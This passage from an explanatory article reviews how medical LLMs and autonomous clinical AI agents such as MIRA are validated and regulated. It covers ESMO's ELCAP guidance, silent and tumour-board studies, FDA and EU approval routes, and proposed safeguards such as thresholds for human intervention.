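- define who will use the device, in what setting, and which tasks belong to the person and which to the system
- present results in a form that users understand and that fits their existing work
- provide training where users need it, and a safe fallback if the system fails
- watch after the product goes on sale for misuse and over-reliance, and correct them
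- tell users about changes to the system so that they can adjust how they work

Monitoring after sale is probably the most valuable of these, because doctors may check a new tool carefully for a month and then stop. But the team kept its recommendations general to fit many kinds of device, and has not yet tested them in pilot projects. Manufacturers still have to decide how much over-reliance is too much. Evaluators could measure reliance with the method used by Chanda and colleagues, which separately counts how often physicians accept correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice.

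### ELCAP

Gilbert and Kather co-wrote ELCAP, the European Society for Medical Oncology's 2025 guidance on using LLMs in clinical practice. Kather led the work, according to *Safe use of large language models in oncology* (2025), an account from the Dresden cancer centre NCT/UCC. The 20-member panel covered oncology, AI, biostatistics, digital health, ethics and the patient's perspective.

*ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a literature review followed by a Delphi process, conducted between November 2024 and February 2025. In a Delphi process, experts rate draft statements separately, see the group's ratings, and rate the statements again, usually after revisions, until enough experts agree. Separate ratings make it harder for one senior member to sway the rest. The panel agreed on 23 statements and sorted them by who uses the tool.

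| Type of use | Examples | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Patients | Chatbots for education and symptom support | Supervised care pathways, explicit escalation to a professional, robust data protection |
| 2. Clinicians | Decision support, documentation, translation | Formal validation, stated limitations, explicit human accountability for clinical decisions |
| 3. Background systems in hospitals | Data extraction, automatic summaries, matching patients to trials | Testing before deployment, continuous monitoring for bias and changes in performance, institutional governance, re-validation when processes or data sources change |

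The safeguards for patients suit an app that a clinic offers, where a nurse might see a worrying answer about fever during chemotherapy and call the patient. They don't cover the general chatbots that many patients already use. Miriam Koopman, a co-author, said in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* that it is not yet clear how to guide patients towards appropriate use. She also warned that a vague or partial question can produce a misleading reply.

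AI systems that run in the background make automation bias harder to avoid, because a doctor can't question an AI summary without knowing that a model wrote it. Under the guidance, clinicians should therefore know when such systems are running, according to Healthcare in Europe's *New 3-tier framework sets safety standards for LLMs in oncology*. Koopman notes that gaps in a patient's record can lead a model to invent clinical details. A doctor who reads only the summary would not see that information was missing from the record or that the model had invented details.

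Expert consensus can show that informed people from several fields consider a precaution reasonable, which helps a hospital that has to write a policy before trials exist. Gilbert also wants pragmatic EU-wide standards because countries apply the rules differently, and a shared list of safeguards is a plausible start. But a Delphi process measures agreement, and experts can agree on a safeguard that does not work. For example, the statement on human accountability establishes who is responsible for a decision, but it does not make that person better at spotting a wrong answer. The panel also finished before the trial in Pakistan and the dermatology experiment took place, so it could not consider their results.

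### Validation on real cases

ELCAP requires validation, and Truhn and Kather describe how to do it in stages. They consider rankings on narrow benchmarks a poor guide to clinical use. A developer should first run a silent study, in which the system answers real cases and researchers compare its answers with the doctors' decisions, without showing the answers to clinicians. Evaluation should then cover several hospitals, because a model tuned on one hospital's records can perform worse on another's, and the outcomes should be fixed in advance. Only a system that performs steadily across sites should inform decisions. Every new version needs repeat testing and a traceable approval before a vendor can replace the model.

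Much of the published evidence does not reach the silent stage. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the records of 30 patients who had already had surgery. A tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a patient's treatment, had discussed each of them. The model's recommendation fully matched the German guidelines in 21 cases, the same number as the board's. But Krollmann and colleagues asked the model about each case three times and took the majority answer, whereas a doctor might ask only once. The repeated runs fully agreed in only 68% of comparisons against three sets of guidelines.

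Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), again including Kather, ran a silent study in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*. Their system, HemaGuide, gives an LLM guideline flowcharts and more than 2,000 past tumour-board cases to help it recommend treatment for blood cancers. Over one month it processed 64 consecutive cases, and its recommendations agreed with the board's in 82.8% of them. On 555 cases from a second academic centre, agreement was 81.8%. The team found hallucinations in 2 of 664 evaluated cases.

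Taking every case as it arrived prevents developers from choosing easy ones, and the similar result at the second centre makes it unlikely that HemaGuide merely reproduces one hospital's habits. But agreement with a board is an imperfect measure because the board can be wrong. A silent study also cannot detect automation bias because clinicians never see the output.

Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, went a step further and showed a tumor board recommendations from AI models. They studied 17 patients at the university hospital in Mainz, using Gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, two models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The board saw the recommendations only after it had discussed each patient as usual and reached a decision. It could then change that decision if a recommendation revealed something it had overlooked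 or misjudged. The ethics committee had insisted on both conditions.

The board changed one recommendation, adding a follow-up examination after Gemma flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. The models were much worse at choosing treatment, proposing the same first-line treatment as the board in 6 and 7 of the 17 cases. Board members found potentially hazardous information in 27% of their ratings of Gemma and 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss. In some cases the models mistook a diagnostic procedure for surgical removal of the tumour, or ignored earlier radiotherapy that was in the documents.

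These error rates apply to small models without access to the guideline texts, and larger ones would probably do better. The finding about usefulness is also tentative. Buhr and colleagues estimate that a study would need 240 patients to detect an improvement in the board's recommendations, and the ethics committee's rule limited the number of changes.

The step most worth copying is that the board decided before seeing a model's plan. It therefore could not adopt that plan in place of forming its own, and none of the hazardous advice entered its recommendations. The drawback is that the model saves no time on the decision, and a board that has just agreed may be reluctant to reopen the case. A board of about 11 specialists is also a stronger check than one doctor at the end of a shift. Answering first did not stop many of the dermatologists from giving up correct answers.

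The models in Mainz only gave advice, and ELCAP covers only assistive systems like these. It leaves systems that act without a prompt to future guidance. Kather writes in *Shaping the use of AI in oncology* that the society's task forces are already working on recommendations meant to keep clinicians in control of these systems.

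## Autonomous agents and the proposed routes to approval

An assistive LLM might suggest a CT scan to a doctor, who decides whether to order it. An AI agent can order the scan itself, read the report and choose the next step. The agent's language model plans the steps of a task and controls the tools needed to carry them out, with little or no prompting between steps. It also handles errors and detects when the task is complete. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) lists tools such as databases and programs for image analysis, note-taking and managing patient data.

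An agent may order a drug based on a wrong answer before anybody reads that answer, whereas a wrong answer from an assistive system harms a patient only if somebody acts on it.

### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

In June 2026, Kather's group published *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* in *Nature*. The paper reports a test of a medical agent called MIRA. Its 20 authors include Dyke Ferber and Kather, but not Gilbert.

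The team recreated 574 real cases from MIMIC-IV, a US database of hospital records, in a simulated record system. A second language model played each patient, using the documented history to answer questions. MIRA had eleven tools and over 85,000 possible actions, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). In an example from the supplement to Kather and colleagues' paper, MIRA questioned a patient, then ordered blood tests and a chest CT. It diagnosed pneumonia, admitted the patient, continued their usual medicines and prescribed two antibiotics with exact doses.

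Four board-certified physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same options. Topol reports in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that MIRA's diagnosis was right in 87.8% of these cases and the physicians' in 78.1%. The table breaks down the difference using counts from the supplement.

| Diagnosis | Cases compared | Only MIRA right | Only physicians right | MIRA's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
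| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 | 5 (19%) |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 | 7 (17%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 | 7 (16%) |
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 | 5 (12%) |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 | 3 (7%) |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 45 | 4 | 2 | 2 (4%) |
| Blood clot in the lung | 45 | 3 | 2 | 1 (2%) |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 311 | 48 | 18 | 30 (10%) |

The overall difference is statistically significant. None of the differences for single diagnoses is, once the team corrects for having tested eight of them.

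Pancreatic cancer was the only cancer in the study, and MIRA did no better than the physicians on it. Unlike in the other cases, MIRA could read documents from the patient's earlier visits. The task was to recognise the disease in an emergency department and plan the first steps, so the study provides no evidence about choosing chemotherapy or any other long-term cancer treatment.

MIRA ordered 51% of the blood tests in the original records, while the physicians ordered 28%. It was more sparing with scans. For 130 patients, it ordered fewer scans that were not in the record than the physicians did, and for 22 it ordered more. But for 45 patients it also missed more of the recorded scans than the physicians did, and for 22 it missed fewer.

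MIRA followed treatment guidelines much more often than the physicians did, but painkillers account for 99 of its net lead of 157 guideline items. The physicians may have left out pain relief because the patients were simulated.

Topol reports that 99.8% of MIRA's 468 medication orders were correct for indication and safety. That figure doesn't cover every field of an order. One physician reviewed the orders, which came from 56 patients, and marked the dose value as incorrect in 11 and the route (such as oral or intravenous) in 15. In a separate safety review, MIRA correctly started two overlapping blood thinners for a clot in the lung but didn't document when to stop one of them. A ward team would typically clarify this later, the supplement notes, but an agent working without one would have to specify it correctly itself.

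### Objections to the comparison with physicians

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models* collects criticism from several researchers. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that MIRA's extra blood tests could explain its higher accuracy. This is a fair objection to the claim that MIRA reasons better, but it matters less to a hospital, which might gladly pay for a few more routine blood tests to get more correct diagnoses.

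Xing also attributes most of MIRA's lead to conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis, and says the gap is smallest for pneumonia and urinary tract infections. The supplement's counts contradict this, because each pair of conditions contributes 12 cases to MIRA's net lead of 30.

Two of the researchers raise possible contamination, meaning that the model's training data may have included the test material. Midhun Parakkal Unni, also at Sheffield, points out that LLMs may have been trained on papers that use the same database. The study can't rule this out, but a silent study on newly arriving patients, like the one Kather's group ran with HemaGuide, would rule it out.

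The most serious limitation is that no real patients took part. When a physician checked a sample of the simulated patients' answers, 99.3% were consistent with the record, whereas real patients forget their medicines and describe pain badly. BJGP Life's *AI in primary care* warns that simulations between two LLMs do not reliably predict performance with people. MIRA could also obtain results only for tests the original doctors had ordered, so the study could not show whether it would catch something they had all overlooked. Finally, the simulated patients did not get worse if MIRA prescribed the wrong drug, so the simulation barely tested the ability to act, which is what separates an agent from an adviser.

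Topol's statement that complications such as anxious patients and patients who spoke no English did not affect MIRA's performance is true of appendicitis, where it stayed at ten out of ten, but not of gallbladder cases. On ten of those, all six complications lowered its accuracy, and a prompt meant to induce recency bias (giving too much weight to something recent) lowered it from ten correct to six. Ten cases are too few to determine whether MIRA has a weakness here.

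The abstract calls for prospective studies in real settings. Topol considers GPT-4o, the model behind MIRA, already obsolete, so a version with a current model would probably score higher, but that would not fix the simulation's limitations.

### Four ways to let agents onto the market

A year before the MIRA paper, Freyer, Jayabalan, Kather and Gilbert (2025) asked how regulators could approve such systems, in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*. Kather and Gilbert contributed equally. According to TU Dresden, the four expect meaningful use of autonomous agents to remain impossible in the medium term without substantial reform. They argue that device law assumes a product has a narrow purpose, stays the same after sale and works under human oversight. They propose two immediate changes, one medium-term change and one long-term change. Suppose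 a company wanted to sell MIRA to hospitals.

The quickest option is to extend enforcement discretion to agents, leaving some device requirements unenforced. For MIRA, the regulator might waive review before sale as long as a doctor signs every order. This could begin soon and would probably need no new legislation. But it produces no evidence, so a hospital would have no more reason to trust MIRA than before. The FDA's existing discretion for decision support would probably not cover MIRA, because it works in emergencies.

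The other immediate option is a non-device category for systems that have a medical purpose but fall outside traditional device law. The US has a similar exemption for some decision-support software, but it covers only software that works with text and is meant for doctors, as Grätzel von Grätz (2025) explains in *Medical technology*. MIRA reads only text and tables, but it orders drugs and operations, which are plainly medical tasks. Putting it in a non-device category would remove the manufacturer's duty to supply clinical evidence, unless another law restored it.

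The authors consider their medium-term proposal the most effective and realistic. Regulators would develop voluntary alternative pathways and adaptive frameworks to supplement the existing routes. Such a pathway is an optional route to market that relies more on continuing oversight of real-world performance than on one approval before sale. For example, MIRA might start in three hospitals, where it would only draft orders. The company would report every correction doctors made, and the regulator would widen or narrow MIRA's permissions as the data came in. In case of misconduct, the regulator could move the product to the ordinary route.

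Monitoring detects harm only after it has happened, and rare harm takes a long time to detect. If MIRA seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a hospital that used it on 1,000 patients would have a 37% chance of seeing no such case. The hospital would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and by then MIRA would have harmed three on average. These figures hold only if somebody recognises the harm. If MIRA sends home a patient with a clot in the lung, the patient may collapse a week later and go to a different hospital.

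In the long term, regulators could treat agents somewhat like doctors in training, who gain independence as they show that they can work safely. MIRA might first draft orders, then order routine blood tests alone, and much later start antibiotics. This limits the damage from early mistakes better than the other proposals do. But unlike a trainee who has passed an exam, a model that has passed a test can be replaced overnight by its vendor. Competence may also transfer less well between tasks than it does in people. MIRA diagnosed every appendicitis case correctly but had no advantage over the physicians on pancreatic cancer. A regulator would therefore have to test each permission separately and repeat the tests after every major update.

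Gilbert and Kather also discuss regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new product under a regulator's close supervision. They think sandboxes are useful for testing but do not scale to widespread deployment, because each one takes too much of the regulator's resources and commitment. The same objection applies, less strongly, to their preferred pathway, because someone at the regulator has to read the performance data from every hospital and decide what to do about it.

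### Enforcement in 2024, discretion in 2025

In 2024, Gilbert and Kather said authorities had a responsibility to act against unapproved products that are clearly medical devices. In 2025, they proposed that regulators extend their practice of not enforcing some requirements. Freyer co-wrote both papers, so a change of lead author doesn't explain the difference.

The two positions are compatible if discretion means a published decision about a defined group of products. Nobody decided that an app selling an "AI Doctor" to the public should be exempt from the rules. A hospital agent would operate among clinicians, and the regulator would know where it was running. The regulator could waive the full review if the company registered the agent, reported serious errors and sold it only for supervised use, and could enforce those conditions strictly. A workable route for serious developers might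 also make it easier to justify removing the clearly unsafe apps.

But TU Dresden's account of the proposal mentions no such conditions. Without them, discretion would turn the inaction that Gilbert and Kather criticised in 2024 into official policy. It would also penalise any company that had already paid for full approval, since its competitors could sell their products without it.

Gilbert has not become a general supporter of deregulation. In early 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives proposed recognising AI systems as practitioners who can prescribe drugs. In the title of an article responding to the bill, Gilbert, T. Dai and Rebecca Mathias expressed "consternation" that it coincided with "haphazard cuts at the FDA".

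### Approved devices and the law in late 2026

On 1 April 2025, Grätzel von Grätz quoted Gilbert as saying he knew of no approved medical device based on an LLM. Nine days later, VDE (2025), a German technology organisation that had worked with the manufacturer, announced the approval of one, Prof. Valmed. A notified body, a private organisation that assesses devices for the EU market, had certified it in class IIb. The product is a chatbot for medical professionals that searches a database of validated sources and cites them in its answers, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*.

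The US case is less clear. The FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December 2025 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2025). McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company described the app as the first cleared software device with patient-facing LLMs. But MedTech Dive wrote after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way".

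The FDA's own *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains some of the confusion. It never mentions a language model, but it describes a conversation service that talks to patients and describes how the software computes insulin instructions from a plan set by the clinician. The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The company submitted usability studies and software tests but no clinical study, because the FDA accepted the app as substantially equivalent to an older insulin system. The case shows that a company can get a conversational agent cleared under the existing rules if conventional software makes the risky decision, but it leaves open whether the FDA would let a language model choose the dose.

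UpDoc also came with a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves certain kinds of future changes in advance. For example, the company may add languages or new insulin products as long as every software test passes and the dosing logic stays deterministic. This is a modest, existing form of adaptive regulation, and it works because the company can list the changes beforehand.

Both products are consistent with the 2025 paper, which accepted that regulators could approve narrowly defined applications. Neither does anything close to what MIRA did in simulation. A generative model for chest X-rays got the FDA's breakthrough device designation in 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). That status speeds up review but does not permit sale.

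The FDA has not yet published its planned policy on generative devices. It published a discussion paper in August 2026, and comments closed on 19 October. The agency states on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the document is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

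The paper proposes rating a product's risk on two scales: how far the software goes from giving information to acting on its own, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. MIRA would rank near the top of both. The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents in the paper but asks whether they need additional evaluation and oversight. According to the FDA's announcement, the paper also suggests a competency assessment inspired by how physicians are trained, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. Freyer and colleagues make a similar long-term proposal, but they apply the comparison with physicians to gaining autonomy in stages, while the FDA applies it to testing before sale.

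In the EU, according to Grätzel von Grätz in April 2025, AI software in class IIa or above under the Medical Device Regulation also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Act adds duties on data governance and automated monitoring, and hospitals that use the software must organise human supervision on site. Thorsten Prinz of VDE considered the extra work manageable and expected that manufacturers could retrain a product within limits that a notified body had approved in advance. Gilbert was more worried that Europe would fall behind.

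### The case for keeping strict approval before sale

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether more uncertainty before sale could be acceptable in exchange for robust monitoring afterwards. This exchange is the central idea of the voluntary pathway. The main argument against it is that patients bear the extra uncertainty, and a patient who arrives unconscious in an emergency department can't decline to take part. Review before sale also gives a company a strong reason to run a trial. Once hospitals have bought the product and built their routines around it, the company has less to gain from finding out that it doesn't work.

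BMJ Group's *Regulating AI in healthcare* notes that small trials, with fixed staffing and documentation, do not match the conditions in which hospitals later use a product. Supporters of the pathway can therefore reply that studies before sale are a poor guide. The mismatch is a good reason to monitor products after sale but a weak reason to demand less beforehand, because a system that fails under favourable conditions is unlikely to do better in a busy ward.

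The same article raises doubts about whether UK regulators have the capacity to keep pace as the health service moves from pilots to wide use. Capacity is probably the decisive practical question, because a regulator that lacks the staff to remove a blood-pressure app that includes a chatbot doctor is unlikely to track thousands of changing agents in real time.

Gilbert, Anett Schönfelder and five others, not including Kather, have proposed a partial remedy for Europe. They consider European oversight too fragmented among the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and expert panels, with no central structure responsible for strategy. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Europe needs stronger regulatory science for medical AI and MedTech* (2026) describes their call for academic centres of excellence in regulatory science, which the US has had for over a decade and the UK recently introduced.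 The centres would develop evaluation methods, look for emerging risks and train people.

Such centres would improve the methods for monitoring agents. They could work out, for example, how many patients a hospital must monitor before it can trust an agent with a new task. But they would not supply the inspectors or make binding decisions, and the authors concede that the centres' findings could go unused without defined links to EU institutions.

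### Safeguards built into the agent

Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, ask how developers and hospitals should constrain an agent, whichever route it takes to market. Kather and Jayabalan are among the co-authors, and Gilbert is not. They propose:

- a separate ethical reasoning module that reviews the agent's decisions and keeps a record for auditors
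- defined conditions under which a human must step in, such as high-risk or irreversible treatment
- a profile of each patient's values and wishes, which the patient can update
- tools and training for hospital ethics committees that review agents' decisions
- an open international collection of ethical test cases
- regulatory sandboxes, as time-limited trials in real clinics

Their example is a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment after two therapies have failed. The agent overrides the patient's wishes if it recommends palliative care, but the side effects of a third therapy may kill the patient. A preference profile would help by making the wish explicit, but would not settle how much weight it deserves.

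The reasoning module seems the weakest proposal. If it is also a language model, it may share the agent's blind spots, and Bisson and colleagues want regulators to approve it as well, which adds a second system to validate. Their recommendation of sandboxes conflicts little with the 2025 paper, which Kather and Jayabalan also co-wrote, because that paper rejected sandboxes only as a way to deploy agents widely. But Bisson and colleagues want medical agents in general to go through a sandbox, and with enough agents the regulator would run short of staff again.

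The conditions for human intervention are the most useful part and would suit MIRA well. The supplement already suggests holding all of an agent's drafts until a physician approves them, and Kather compares agents to an aircraft's autopilot, with physicians ultimately responsible. But approving every draft would expose the physician to automation bias dozens of times a shift. A threshold could let routine blood tests proceed without approval and reserve the physician's attention for operations and dangerous drugs.

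The threshold should depend on the type of action, not on the agent's own estimate of risk. An agent that mistakes a clot in the lung for a pulled muscle would also rate the case as low-risk, so it would never ask for help. For the same reason, sending a patient home from the emergency department should count as a high-risk action, even though it involves no drug or operation.
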